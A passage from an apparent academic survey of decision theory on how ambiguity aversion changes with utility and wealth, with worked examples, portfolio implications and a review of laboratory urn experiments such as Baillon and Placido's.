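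Suppose one of two technical standards will be adopted, and each state corresponds to one standard. A firm can lobby for either, and the one it lobbies for has a 60% chance of being adopted. Let h be the square root. The firm values (0, 4) at (0.6 × 2)² = 1.44, which is less than the sure 2 it would get from an even mixture of (0, 4) and (4, 0). But it values (1, 3) and (3, 1) at 2.07 each, so it loses by mixing these two evenly. The firm can gain from lobbying only if it has a stake in which standard is adopted, and a complete hedge removes that stake. The benefit of lobbying outweighs the firm's dislike of ambiguity when the stake is small, but not when it is large.

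If h has decreasing absolute risk aversion, adding k to the profile raises the value for each q, and therefore the maximum, by at least k. For the square root, adding 1 to (0, 4) raises its value from 1.44 to 3.03. Decreasing relative risk aversion carries over in the same way. With h(t) = t + √t, the firm values (0, 4) at 2.138 and (0, 2) at 1.032, which is less than half as much. So both kinds of decreasing ambiguity aversion are possible without a consistent preference for mixing.

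For the square root, we can write out the max–inf form in full. If q and p now stand for the probabilities of the first state, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for equal weights gives

G_q(t, p) = t(q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p)).

At q = ½ this is the earlier formula, t/(4p(1 − p)). The firm first chooses q = 0.4 or q = 0.6, and the infimum over p then represents its worry that the resulting odds may be wrong. For (1, 3), it chooses q = 0.4, and the minimising p is about 0.54.

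In this reading, Theorem 1 means that the firm has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion whatever action it takes. In the other reading, Pessimism has this property whatever Optimism chooses. The readings fit different situations. For example, someone betting on an urn can't change its contents, so a maximum over priors has to come from optimism.

### Parallel results on financial risk

Several of these proofs adapt work on risk measures, which assign a capital requirement to a financial position. A risk measure ρ is star-shaped if a position scaled down by a factor γ needs at most γ times the capital, ρ(γX) ≤ γρ(X). It is cash-subadditive if adding a sure gain k lowers the requirement by at most k, ρ(X + k) ≥ ρ(X) − k. Fabbri and colleagues credit Castagnoli and colleagues, who characterised star-shaped risk measures that are also constant additive, and Han and colleagues, who wrote cash-subadditive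 risk measures as minima of quasiconvex functions.

To compare these results with ours, we set I = −ρ. A minimum of quasiconvex functions then becomes a maximum of quasiconcave ones, as in the general form above, but the two inequalities become I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ) and I(φ + k) ≤ I(φ) + k, which are subhomogeneity and constant subadditivity. These are the properties of increasing ambiguity aversion, so the methods carry over to decreasing ambiguity aversion only after we reverse the inequalities.

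Castagnoli and colleagues' class lies between the variational rule and its dual-self version. Each cost function available to Optimism must have a minimum of 0, so whichever one Optimism chooses, Pessimism follows an ordinary variational rule. Chandrasekher and colleagues report that this requirement adds a weak preference for hedging, meaning that if f is at least as good as a constant act x, any mixture of f and x is also at least as good as x. Agents who seek ambiguity can violate this condition, which is why they require only that the highest of these minimums be 0 in the dual-self version.

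### Weights that depend on the value of the act

In Fabbri and colleagues' formulas, two equally good acts can have different sets of costs. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, instead lets the agent's treatment of ambiguity vary only with the value of the act. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each level v strictly between them has a capacity ν_v. An act's value is the level v at which its Choquet integral under ν_v equals v, so all acts with value v share the same event weights.

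Suppose there are two states, each with weight 0.3 + 0.4v at level v. The value of (0, 0.5) solves v = 0.5(0.3 + 0.4v), so v = 0.1875.

| Profile | Value | Weight on each state | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.8125 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

This agent avoids ambiguity at low levels and seeks it at high ones. The bets (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) are each worth 0.8125, but their even mixture is worth 0.75, so the value function is not quasiconcave. Ozbek shows that mixtures of acts worth v are always worth at least v exactly when ν_v is convex. In this example, ν_v is convex only when v is at most ½.

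The agent also has both kinds of decreasing ambiguity aversion, as does any agent in this class whose event weights never fall as v rises. Suppose φ is worth v. Under the weights at v, the Choquet integral of φ + k is v + k. The weights at v + k are at least as high, so they give an integral of at least v + k, and φ + k is worth at least that much. For scaling, the Choquet integral of γφ under the weights at v is γv. The weights at the lower level γv are no higher, so γφ is worth at most γv.

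Unlike the sets of costs and confidence functions, the capacities are unique, and an experimenter can in principle measure them from simple bets. If the agent is indifferent between v for sure and a bet that gives v + a if an event A occurs and v − b otherwise, then ν_v(A) = b/(a + b). Repeating the measurement at different levels of v shows how the weight changes. Ozbek proves that the weights are the same at every level exactly when I is constant additive, which gives the ordinary Choquet rule.

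The main restriction is an axiom about comonotonic acts, which offer no hedge against each other. If two such acts are equally good, any mixture of them must be just as good. The square-root agent violates this axiom, because it finds (0, 4) as good as a sure 1 but values an even mixture of the two at 1.31, so Ozbek's theorem does not cover this agent, although Fabbri and colleagues' theorems do.

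A change in the event weights may mean that, at a higher level, the agent sees the odds differently or minds the same ambiguity less. Ozbek's capacities do not separate these two explanations. A companion paper, *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026), tries to separate them with a version of the smooth model in which both the beliefs and the transforming function h may depend on the level.

The states there fall into groups, and each candidate prior puts all of its probability on one group, so the state that occurs reveals which prior was right. In the example of the manager and the experts, the state would have to record which expert was right as well as whether the venture succeeded. At level v, an act is worth v if

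Σ q_v(A) h_v(m_{v,A}) = h_v(v),

where the sum runs over the groups A, q_v(A) is the weight on group A, and m_{v,A} is the act's expected utility under that group's prior.

To measure the beliefs, an experimenter lowers the utility in one state and raises it in another until the agent is indifferent. Within a group, the two changes offset each other in a fixed proportion, which gives the ratio of the two states' probabilities. Between groups, the compensation that the agent requires depends on both the weights and the curvature of h_v, so it does not give the ratio directly. The method does not work for an agent who is neutral to ambiguity, because changes in different groups then also offset each other in a fixed proportion and the experimenter can't tell the groups apart.

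Ozbek finds that choices identify the beliefs at each level, but that differences between the functions h_v need not reflect differences in attitude. Further conditions on choices across levels determine whether a single h is enough. If it is, only the agent's beliefs change with the level.

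## Changes in wealth instead of utility

So far, a sure gain has meant the same increase in utility in every state. But people usually gain and lose money, and a gift of money adds the same utility in every state only if utility is linear in money. For the agent with u($z) = 0.4√z, a gift of $100 changes the utility profile of a bet that pays $100 or nothing from (0, 4) to (4, 5.66). Utility rises by 4 in the worse state and by only 1.66 in the better one, so the gift neither adds a constant to the profile nor scales it.

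In their paper on wealth effects, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define changes in ambiguity aversion in terms of money instead of utility. Let f + w be the act that pays w more than f in every state. The agent prefers f to g at wealth w exactly when they prefer f + w to g + w as final outcomes. Ambiguity aversion is wealth-decreasing if the agent's preferences are always more ambiguity averse, in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense, at a lower wealth than at a higher one. An agent who chooses an ambiguous act over a lottery when poorer must then still choose it when richer. Ambiguity aversion is wealth-increasing if the reverse comparison holds, and wealth-constant if both hold.

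### Why risk attitudes have to stay fixed

Under this definition, an agent fits one of the three categories only if wealth never affects how the agent ranks lotteries. This is because Ghirardato and Marinacci's comparison also applies when f is itself a lottery, so any preference between two lotteries at the lower wealth must also hold at the higher one. Two expected utility rankings related in this way are identical. For such an agent, the utility v(z) of a sum z must be linear or exponential. Up to the choice of units, v(z) is −exp(−αz) for a risk-averse agent, z for a risk-neutral one and exp(αz) for a risk-loving one, with α > 0.

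Without this restriction, changes in risk attitude would count as changes in ambiguity attitude. Suppose an agent is neutral to ambiguity and has the utility function √z. With no other wealth, the agent prefers $30 for sure (utility 5.48) to a fair coin flip for $100 (utility 5). If the agent already has $100, it prefers the coin flip (utility 12.07) to the $30 (utility 11.40). The first preference disappears when the agent becomes richer, so the agent isn't wealth-decreasing. The second disappears when the agent becomes poorer, so the agent isn't wealth-increasing either. The agent is therefore not wealth-constant, despite being neutral to ambiguity at every level of wealth.

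In an earlier draft, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues defend the restriction by analogy with consumer theory, where economists separate the two effects of a price change by holding one of them fixed. They have also considered weaker comparisons. One compares lotteries only with acts that pay a sure sum in each state, but for maxmin and Choquet agents it still leads to constant risk aversion except in degenerate cases. Another compares only bets and lotteries with two outcomes. It allows any risk attitude, but under it two maxmin agents can count as equally ambiguity averse even when one has a strictly larger set of priors. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Wang that uses another comparison and needs no assumption about risk.

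### From money to utility

With v(z) = −exp(−αz), a gift of w multiplies every utility by γ = exp(−αw), a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent finds a lottery x as good as f at wealth w, meaning that f + w is as good as x + w. Then I(γφ) = γu(x), where φ is the utility profile of f, so the agent's valuation of φ at wealth w is I(γφ)/γ. Ambiguity aversion falls with wealth when this valuation is never below I(φ), that is, when I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ).

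If v is linear, the gift adds w to every utility and the valuation is I(φ + w) − w, so the condition is constant superadditivity. If v(z) = exp(αz), the gift multiplies every utility by a factor above 1, which reverses the scaling inequality. The conditions in the table hold for every profile φ, every γ between 0 and 1, and every k ≥ 0.

| Ambiguity aversion | Risk averse | Risk neutral | Risk loving |
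|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-decreasing | I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ) | I(φ + k) ≥ I(φ) + k | I(γφ) ≤ γI(φ) |
| Wealth-constant | I(γφ) = γI(φ) | I(φ + k) = I(φ) + k | I(γφ) = γI(φ) |
| Wealth-increasing | I(γφ) ≤ γI(φ) | I(φ + k) ≤ I(φ) + k | I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ) |

These conditions look so different because I measures value in units of utility while wealth is in units of money. Let c(f) = v⁻¹(I(u(f))) be the sure sum of money that the agent finds as good as f (not to be confused with the cost c(p) of a prior). For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, ambiguity aversion is wealth-decreasing exactly when

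c(f + w) ≥ c(f) + w for every act f and every w ≥ 0.

For a risk-neutral agent this is the condition in the table. For a risk-averse one, c(f) = −log(−I(φ))/α. If I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ), then −I(γφ) is at most −γI(φ), and so

c(f + w) = −log(−I(γφ))/α ≥ −log(γ)/α − log(−I(φ))/α = w + c(f).

The risk-loving case is similar, and the steps also work in reverse.

The next table applies the exponential rule, −log E[exp(−φ)], with equal weights on two states, to a bet that pays 0 or log 2 ≈ 0.693. The agent then receives another log 2 in each state.

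| Utility of money | c(f) | c(f + log 2) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −exp(−z) | 0.247 | 0.960 | 0.713 |
| z | 0.288 | 0.981 | 0.693 |
| exp(z) | 0.322 | 0.942 | 0.620 |

In the first row, the bet's utilities are −1 and −½, and I is −0.781. The gift halves both utilities and raises I to −0.383, slightly above half of −0.781. The same functional I can therefore give wealth-decreasing, wealth-constant or wealth-increasing ambiguity aversion, depending only on the agent's attitude to risk.

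### What the familiar rules imply

The table's pattern holds for every variational rule except maxmin. These rules are concave, so I(γφ) ≥ γI(φ) whether 0 is the upper or the lower limit of the utility scale. If an agent has constant absolute risk aversion, ambiguity aversion is therefore wealth-decreasing when the agent is risk averse and wealth-increasing when the agent is risk loving. Under the utility-based definition, the same agents have constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

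Maxmin, Choquet and the other invariant biseparable rules satisfy both equalities in the middle row. If agents who use these rules have constant absolute risk aversion, their ambiguity aversion does not change with wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. Evidence that such agents' ambiguity aversion does change with wealth would therefore rule out all these rules.

Among risk-averse agents who like to hedge, the wealth-constant ones are exactly those with a version of confidence preferences adapted to negative utilities:

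I(φ) = min over p of d(p) ∫φ dp.

The formula multiplies by the confidence d(p) instead of dividing by it, because multiplying a negative number by a factor below 1 raises it.

For example, let v(z) = −exp(−z) and h(t) = −t² for negative t, with equal weights on two states. The bet on log 2 is worth 0.235 before the gift and 0.928 after it, an increase of exactly log 2. Under the utility-based definition, however, this agent's absolute ambiguity aversion is increasing. The bet's utility profile, (−1, −0.5), has an ambiguity premium of 0.041 in units of utility, and adding 0.25 to both utilities raises the premium to 0.059.

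Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive conditions on h for the smooth ambiguity model. With A(t) = −h″(t)/h′(t) as before, and assuming constant absolute risk aversion, an agent has wealth-decreasing ambiguity aversion for every weighting of the candidate priors exactly when

- A(t) never rises with t, if the agent is risk neutral;
- |t|A(t) never rises as t approaches 0 from below, if the agent is risk averse;
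- tA(t) never rises with t, if the agent is risk loving.

The exponential h, which Klibanoff and colleagues associate with constant ambiguity aversion, makes ambiguity aversion constant in wealth only if the agent is risk neutral. If the agent is risk averse, A stays the same but |t| shrinks as wealth rises, so ambiguity aversion falls.

### Scaling toward the best outcome

The utilities −exp(−αz) are all negative and approach 0 only as wealth grows without limit. A gift therefore shrinks a risk-averse agent's utility profile toward 0, the upper bound of utility. If α = 1, a gift of log 2 has the same effect on expected utility as a fair coin flip that replaces the act's payoff with an unlimited fortune on heads. Decreasing relative ambiguity aversion, as Fabbri and colleagues define it, instead concerns mixtures with the worst outcome.

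Baillon and Placido treat the two kinds of scaling as interchangeable. Their tests mix acts with a prize of €0. For risk-averse subjects with constant absolute risk aversion, they interpret increasing relative ambiguity aversion in these tests as wealth-decreasing ambiguity aversion, and decreasing relative ambiguity aversion as wealth-increasing. This does not follow from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' theorem, because a gift does not scale these subjects' utilities toward the utility of €0.

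The translation can even reverse the answer. Suppose that payoffs cannot fall below 0 and that v(z) = −exp(−z). We add 1 to every utility so that the worst payoff has utility 0, and apply the rule with h(t) = t + √t on this new scale, with equal weights on two states. The agent finds the bet on log 2 as good as a known 35.9% chance of the same prize. If a coin flip can cancel the bet, the figure drops to 16.9%, which is less than half of 35.9%. The agent thus has decreasing relative ambiguity aversion in the test, and the translation would classify the agent as wealth-increasing. But the bet is worth 0.198 in money, and 0.974 after a gift of log 2, so its value rises by 0.776, more than the gift of 0.693.

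In fact, this agent's ambiguity aversion falls with wealth for every bet, because both |t| and A(t) fall as utility approaches its upper bound. The translation leads to a different error for the agent with h(t) = −t². That agent values the bet as much as a known 41.9% chance of the prize, or a known 23.2% chance if a coin flip can cancel the bet. Under the translation, the agent would be classified as wealth-decreasing, although the agent is wealth-constant.

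The problem does not arise for risk-neutral subjects, because shifts do not depend on where we put the zero of utility. For risk-averse subjects, an experimenter could instead ask for the sure amount c(f) that the subject finds as good as f, then add w to every payoff and ask again. The two answers give both sides of c(f + w) ≥ c(f) + w. If a separate test confirms constant absolute risk aversion, the experimenter does not need to estimate the subject's utility function.

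### Proportional changes in wealth

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat proportional changes in the same way. Write νf for the act that pays ν times as much as f. An agent's ambiguity aversion can be decreasing, constant or increasing in proportional wealth only if the agent has constant relative risk aversion, so v must be a logarithm or a power function. Given such a v, decreasing aversion means that

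c(νf) ≥ νc(f) for every ν ≥ 1.

If v is the logarithm, multiplying payoffs by ν adds log ν to every utility, so the relevant property is how preferences respond to such shifts. If v is a power function, multiplying payoffs scales the utilities. For a positive power such as 0.4√z, utility is lowest at a payoff of 0, where it equals 0, so the right test is mixing with this worst outcome.

For example, quadrupling the prize in the $100 bet doubles its utility from 4 to 8. Under the square-root rule, the bet's value also quadruples, from $6.25 to $25. With h(t) = t + √t, the value more than quadruples, from $18.00 to $78.07, so ambiguity aversion falls. Under the exponential rule, the value rises only from $2.85 to $3.00.

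Macroeconomists often assume constant relative risk aversion and use the smooth ambiguity model. If they also want ambiguity aversion to stay constant when wealth changes proportionally, the right h depends on v. If v is the logarithm, h must be exponential or linear, but if v is a positive power, h must be a power function or a logarithm.

An agent fits both the absolute and the proportional classification only if v is linear, because only linear utility functions have both constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion.

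### Risk and ambiguity together

The money condition also makes sense when risk attitudes change with wealth. It then concerns the agent's combined aversion to risk and ambiguity. Cherbonnier and Gollier (2011) study this combined aversion in *Decreasing aversion under ambiguity*, and call an agent decreasingly averse if a loss of wealth never makes an unattractive uncertain prospect attractive.

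For the α-maxmin rule, they proved that this holds exactly when v has decreasing absolute risk aversion. To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose an agent rejects a prospect when richer but accepts it when poorer. Mix the prior that is worst for the prospect at the higher wealth, with weight α, and the prior that is best for it at the lower wealth, with weight 1 − α, to form a single lottery. At the higher wealth, this lottery has at most the value that the agent gives the prospect, so an expected utility maximiser with the same v rejects it. At the lower wealth, it has at least that value, so the expected utility maximiser accepts it. This is impossible if v has decreasing absolute risk aversion.

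For the smooth ambiguity model, total aversion is decreasing exactly when both v and the combined function h(v(z)) have decreasing absolute risk aversion. Both conditions are necessary because the agent maximises expected utility with v when all the candidate priors give the same distribution of payoffs, and behaves like an expected utility maximiser with h(v) when each candidate prior puts probability one on a single payoff. They are also sufficient. If v has decreasing absolute risk aversion, a gift of w raises the sure equivalent of the act under each prior by at least w. If h(v) has it as well, the gift also raises the sure equivalent of the whole by at least w.

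The absolute risk aversion of the combined function is

A(v(z)) × v′(z) + a(z),

where a(z) = −v″(z)/v′(z) is the absolute risk aversion of v. The first term depends on the marginal utility of money as well as on h. When marginal utility falls fast enough, this term can fall even if A rises. In an example of Cherbonnier and Gollier, v(z) = √z and A(t) = 2t, so the utility-based definition gives increasing absolute ambiguity aversion. But the combined coefficient is 1 + 1/(2z), which falls with wealth.

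In their earlier draft, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extended the α-maxmin result to all invariant biseparable preferences. They warn that, in general, the total of risk and ambiguity aversion may fall with wealth even if ambiguity aversion rises, provided that risk aversion falls by enough. We therefore can't infer from the total alone whether ambiguity aversion rises or falls.

### Predictions for portfolios

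Suppose an investor with wealth w puts the sum β into an asset with an ambiguous return r and the rest into a safe asset with return r₀. Final wealth is wr₀ + β(r − r₀). If the investor is wealth-constant, the money value of this portfolio is

wr₀ + c(β(r − r₀)).

Wealth enters only through the first term, so it doesn't affect which β is best. An investor who is also risk averse, likes to hedge and holds some of both assets therefore keeps the same sum in the ambiguous asset as they get richer, so its share of the portfolio falls. If ambiguity aversion is instead constant in proportional wealth, the share stays the same. A constant share is thus consistent with constant relative attitudes to both risk and ambiguity. If the share changes for someone with constant relative risk aversion, we can rule out maxmin and Choquet preferences.

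The behavior of investors with wealth-decreasing ambiguity aversion is harder to characterize. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved in two cases that such an investor, starting with some of both assets, invests at least as much when richer. In the first, the investor is risk-neutral and uses the smooth model with a concave h that has decreasing absolute risk aversion. In the second, the investor is risk-averse with constant absolute risk aversion and uses Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule.

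For the second case, let θ = 1 and v(z) = −exp(−z). The investor then behaves like an expected utility maximiser whose absolute risk aversion, 1 + exp(−z), falls with wealth. Suppose the safe asset keeps its value and the uncertain asset either doubles or halves, with equal reference weights. The investor puts about 0.34 into the uncertain asset when wealth is 1 and about 0.41 when wealth is 2.

Under ambiguity, an investor who is more willing to accept uncertain prospects does not necessarily invest more. Cherbonnier and Gollier give an example of a maxmin investor with the utility function z − 1/z, which has decreasing absolute risk aversion. By their theorem, any prospect this investor accepts when poorer is also acceptable when richer. The safe return is zero, and the investor considers two possible distributions for the gain or loss per unit of the risky asset.

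| Distribution | Possible gains or losses |
|---|---|
| First | −8 (47.4%), 9 (52.6%) |
| Second | −9 (10.7%), 2 (86.2%), 3 (3.1%) |

At a wealth of 10, the best investment is one unit, where the two distributions give the same expected utility. Under the second distribution alone, the investor would invest less. Extra wealth raises expected utility more under the first distribution than under the second (about 1.120 versus 1.113 per unit of wealth), so the second becomes the worst case at a smaller investment. Just above a wealth of 10, the best investment falls by about 0.07 per unit of extra wealth.

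This cannot happen under maxmin if v is logarithmic or a concave power function. Under the smooth model, it cannot happen if v and h both have decreasing absolute risk aversion and the priors can be ranked so that each better prior makes higher returns relatively more likely across the whole range of returns.

In simulations by Borgonovo and colleagues, fund managers with power utility and an exponential h put a smaller share into the risky asset as wealth rises. We would expect this from the table of conditions, but the managers' option-like pay also affects how much risk they take, so the simulations do not isolate the effect of ambiguity.

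### Choosing between the two approaches

Wealth-based definitions describe changes that economists can observe, such as a tax rebate or a stock market loss, and they lead directly to predictions about portfolios. But they restrict risk attitudes. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier draft, studies commonly find that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, and the absolute classification excludes agents with this attitude. They also cite some contrary evidence. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found roughly constant absolute risk aversion for small payoffs, and the study of *Deal or No Deal* contestants found it among the Germans.

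The utility-based definitions allow any attitude to risk, and an experimenter can implement them by changing the known part of a bet's winning chances. But changing those chances is not the same as changing someone's wealth, so predictions about wealth also require an estimate of v. The two approaches agree on absolute attitudes if v is linear, which may be a reasonable approximation for stakes of a few euros but not for someone's savings.

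When a person's risk aversion falls with wealth, the money condition is enough to determine whether they will accept more uncertain prospects as they get richer, but it combines the effects of risk and ambiguity. Finding out how much of the change is due to ambiguity requires estimating v from choices with known odds and then studying I separately, as in the utility-based approach.

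## Laboratory tests of the properties

Constant additivity and positive homogeneity imply exactly how much the value of an ambiguous bet changes when its known part changes. Baillon and Placido tested these predictions by measuring matching probabilities. The matching probability of a bet is the probability p at which a person finds the bet as good as a lottery that wins a prize with known chance p. If winning the prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, this lottery has utility p, so the matching probability of a bet with profile φ is I(φ). The experimenter can therefore observe I(φ) without estimating the person's utility for money.

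### Adding colours and enlarging the urn

In the experiment, every urn contained ten balls, yellow and green in an unknown proportion, with at least one of each colour. Subjects knew that this proportion was the same in all the urns. The prize was always €30.

To test shifts, Baillon and Placido used an urn that also held five red and five black balls. A bet on yellow has between a 5% and a 45% chance of winning. If red also wins, the chance rises by 25 percentage points however many yellow balls there are, and if both red and black also win, it rises by 50. Each increase is a sure gain in utility, so constant additivity requires the matching probability to rise by exactly the same amount.

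To test scaling, experimenters added losing balls to the urn. When the urn holds only the ten ambiguous balls, a bet on yellow has between a 10% and a 90% chance of winning. Adding ten losing balls halves that chance whatever the proportion of yellow, so positive homogeneity requires the matching probability to halve as well. In other tests, experimenters enlarged an urn from 20 or 30 balls to 60 by adding blue balls that always lost.

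Subjects evaluated six bets involving yellow and the same six with green instead of yellow. For each bet, they went through a list of choices between the bet and known chances of winning €30, and the point where they switched gave the matching probability. The 78 subjects were all recruited at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Baillon and Placido excluded eight who chose a dominated option at least three times and analysed the other 70.

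On average these subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity. For someone neutral to ambiguity, the matching probabilities of two complementary bets, such as yellow and green from the urn of ten, sum to 1, but the subjects' averages summed to between 0.94 and 0.97. Adding winning colours raised matching probabilities by 0.02 to 0.04 more than constant additivity allows. Enlarging the urn left matching probabilities 0.01 to 0.03 below the proportional value. All ten deviations point toward decreasing ambiguity aversion, and nine of them are significant at the 5% level.

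### Individual subjects

Because averages can conceal differences between subjects, Baillon and Placido also classified each subject, counting those with average deviations of up to 5% as constant. Absolute ambiguity aversion was decreasing for 31 subjects, constant for 29 and increasing for 10. For relative ambiguity aversion, the numbers were 34, 26 and 10. The next table combines the two classifications, with the number of ambiguity-averse subjects in brackets.

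| | Increasing relative | Constant relative | Decreasing relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing absolute | 5 (2) | 2 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Constant absolute | 5 (3) | 18 (4) | 6 (3) |
| Decreasing absolute | 0 (0) | 6 (4) | 25 (11) |

The central cell, where maxmin agents belong, has 18 subjects, only 4 of them ambiguity-averse. Variational rules also allow the cell to its left, for a total of 23 subjects, and confidence rules also allow the cell below it, for a total of 24. The largest cell, with 25 subjects, is outside both families. It is also the largest cell among the 29 ambiguity-averse subjects, 11 of whom had decreasing aversion in both senses.

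Five ambiguity-averse subjects fall into cells that are impossible for anyone who consistently prefers to hedge. If I is quasiconcave, constant or decreasing relative aversion rules out strictly increasing absolute aversion, and constant absolute aversion rules out strictly decreasing relative aversion. But five is a small number, and errors in a few answers could have put these subjects in the wrong cells.

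Half of the sample, 35 subjects, counted as neutral to ambiguity, and 6 as ambiguity seeking. Eleven of the neutral subjects still had decreasing absolute aversion, because their attitudes varied slightly around neutrality, from averse in some bets to seeking in others. In a second version of the task, the composition of the urn depended on whether the Dutch stock index would rise or fall during the session. Subjects were neutral on average here, so Baillon and Placido could not apply their tests.

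Baillon and Placido also classified the 50 subjects with constant absolute risk aversion by how their ambiguity aversion would change with wealth. As the previous section explained, this step is valid only for risk-neutral subjects. Baillon and Placido write that a majority of the 22 risk-neutral subjects had wealth-constant ambiguity aversion, but their table shows 11 with wealth-decreasing ambiguity aversion, 8 with constant and 3 with increasing.

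### Distorted odds

A matching probability equals I(φ) only if the person satisfies risk independence, and the subjects' choices with known odds suggest that many did not. On average, they valued a 25% chance of €30 at €8.40 and a 75% chance of €10 at €6.39, although both lotteries have an expected value of €7.50. People with such valuations act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller.

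Drazen Prelec proposed a common formula for this distortion,

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^ρ),

where w(p) is the weight that the person gives to a chance p of winning, and ρ = 1 means no distortion. Baillon and Placido's estimates of ρ for their subjects range from 0.54 to 0.59.

Distortion of this kind can look like decreasing ambiguity aversion. Suppose a person is neutral to ambiguity, thinks every number of yellow balls from one to nine is equally likely, and values a bet at the average of w over the nine possible chances of winning. For the bet on yellow in the urn of 20, these chances run from 5% to 45%. Because w is concave over most of that range, the average is low and the person looks averse to ambiguity. If red and black also win, the chances run from 55% to 95%, where w is convex, and the same person appears to seek ambiguity.

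The next table compares this neutral person (ρ = 0.59) with the actual subjects and with the square-root rule from earlier sections, which also gives equal weight to the nine compositions. The subjects' averages combine yellow and green, and are approximate because we calculated them from published sums and differences.

| Winning colours | Balls in urn | Chance of winning | Subjects | Neutral, distorted odds | Square-root rule |
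|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 10 | 10–90% | 48% | 52.2% | 46.0% |
| Yellow | 20 | 5–45% | 21% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Yellow, red | 20 | 30–70% | 48.5% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
| Yellow, red, black | 20 | 55–95% | 74% | 76.9% | 74.4% |
| Yellow, red, black | 60 | 18–32% | 23% | 24.9% | 24.8% |

If we measure the ambiguity premium from the midpoint of each range, it falls from 4 points to 1.5 and then to 1 as red and black are added to the winning colours. But if we measure it from the neutral person's answers, it is about 3, 2 and 3 points. Distorted odds could therefore explain most of the average deviation when the chance of winning rises by 50 points, and about half of it when the chance rises by 25.

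Baillon and Placido anticipated this problem, and they chose the 5% margin because even a strong distortion (ρ = 0.4) would not bias the shift tests by more than that. But the neutral person's answers already deviate by about 3% in the decreasing direction, so random errors will push such a person past the 5% margin more often in that direction than in the other. This could explain some of the imbalance between the 31 decreasing and 10 increasing subjects.

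The evidence on scaling is stronger. When Baillon and Placido classified subjects, they left out the comparison between the urns of 10 and 20 balls, which is the most sensitive to distorted odds. The comparison between the urns of 30 and 60 balls is the least sensitive, with a bias of only about 0.002 for the neutral person. Subjects deviated by 0.01 on average in that comparison for both yellow and green, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.004. This is good evidence of decreasing relative ambiguity aversion, but the effect is small.

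The size of the problem for the shift tests depends on the true shape of the weighting function. If it is a straight line except for jumps at 0 and 1, the tests remain valid, because the requirement of at least one ball of each ambiguous colour keeps every chance strictly between 0 and 1. That shape fits the subjects' choices between lotteries and sure sums slightly better than Prelec's, but the lotteries used only three probabilities (25%, 50% and 75%), too few to distinguish the two shapes reliably.

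### Paying for one random choice

The way Baillon and Placido paid their subjects may have biased the results in the other direction. Only one choice counted for money, and a choice involving yellow was as likely to count as one involving green, so subjects could have used the random selection as a hedge. To discourage this, Baillon and Placido had a subject draw the choice that would count before each session began, and it stayed in sealed envelopes until the end. They acknowledge that this may not have worked for everyone.

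In *Randomize at your own Risk* (2022), Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li studied how people handle ambiguity when they are paid for one randomly chosen decision. They point out that this was unknown, and that some people may consider each decision in isolation. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues report in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) that, in this experiment, paying for one random choice roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, and about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their decisions rather than considering each in isolation.

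Someone who is neutral in every choice has constant ambiguity aversion in both senses. Hedging would therefore make the ambiguity aversion of Baillon and Placido's subjects look more constant than it is, while distorted odds would make it look less constant.

### Other tests of certainty independence

König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023) tested the axioms behind maxmin and variational preferences directly in *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*. They find that subjects' choices conflict with both certainty independence and its weaker version, and recommend models in which a person's ambiguity attitude depends on the chances of winning. Baillon and Placido's shift tests, which change those chances by a known amount, support the same conclusion. A violation of the weaker axiom is more damaging because it counts against variational, Choquet and maxmin preferences at once.

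Other experiments suggest different reasons for violations. Baillon and Placido note that Stefan Trautmann and Peter Wakker showed in 2018 that people violate these axioms because their attitude to ambiguity differs between gains and losses. Ozbek also cites an experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and coauthors (2017), in which ambiguity attitudes varied with the size of the stakes. Under positive homogeneity, the matching probability should be the same for every prize. Ozbek warns that these findings need not share a mechanism.

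Some patterns that look like violations are consistent with constant additivity. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) reports two experiments with bets on stock indices. Subjects avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

Constant additivity allows this because it links attitudes to unlikely losses with attitudes to likely gains. Suppose a bet loses 4 units of utility if an unlikely event A occurs and nothing otherwise. Adding 4 units in every state turns it into a bet that wins 4 in the likely case that A does not occur. Under constant additivity, both bets have the same ambiguity premium, so an agent who avoids ambiguity in one must avoid it in the other. The same argument links likely losses to unlikely gains. A Choquet agent with a single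 capacity can therefore show all four attitudes.

The pattern is harder to reconcile with a consistent preference for hedging. Seeking ambiguity for unlikely gains can violate Schmeidler's axiom, as Ellsberg's ten-colour urn showed.

Constant additivity fails if someone avoids the unknown urn when a bet offers only gains but prefers it when the bet offers only losses. This pattern is increasing absolute ambiguity aversion, the opposite of what Baillon and Placido found when all outcomes were gains. So whether a sure gain raises or lowers ambiguity aversion may depend on whether it moves the person out of losses.

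### Offering people the coin

Schmeidler's axiom concerns whether people like to hedge, which none of these experiments tests. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, tested this by offering subjects a coin toss between two ambiguous bets. They used two urns, each with 20 white and yellow table tennis balls. One urn had ten of each colour, and the other had unknown proportions. One of the subjects supplied the coin.

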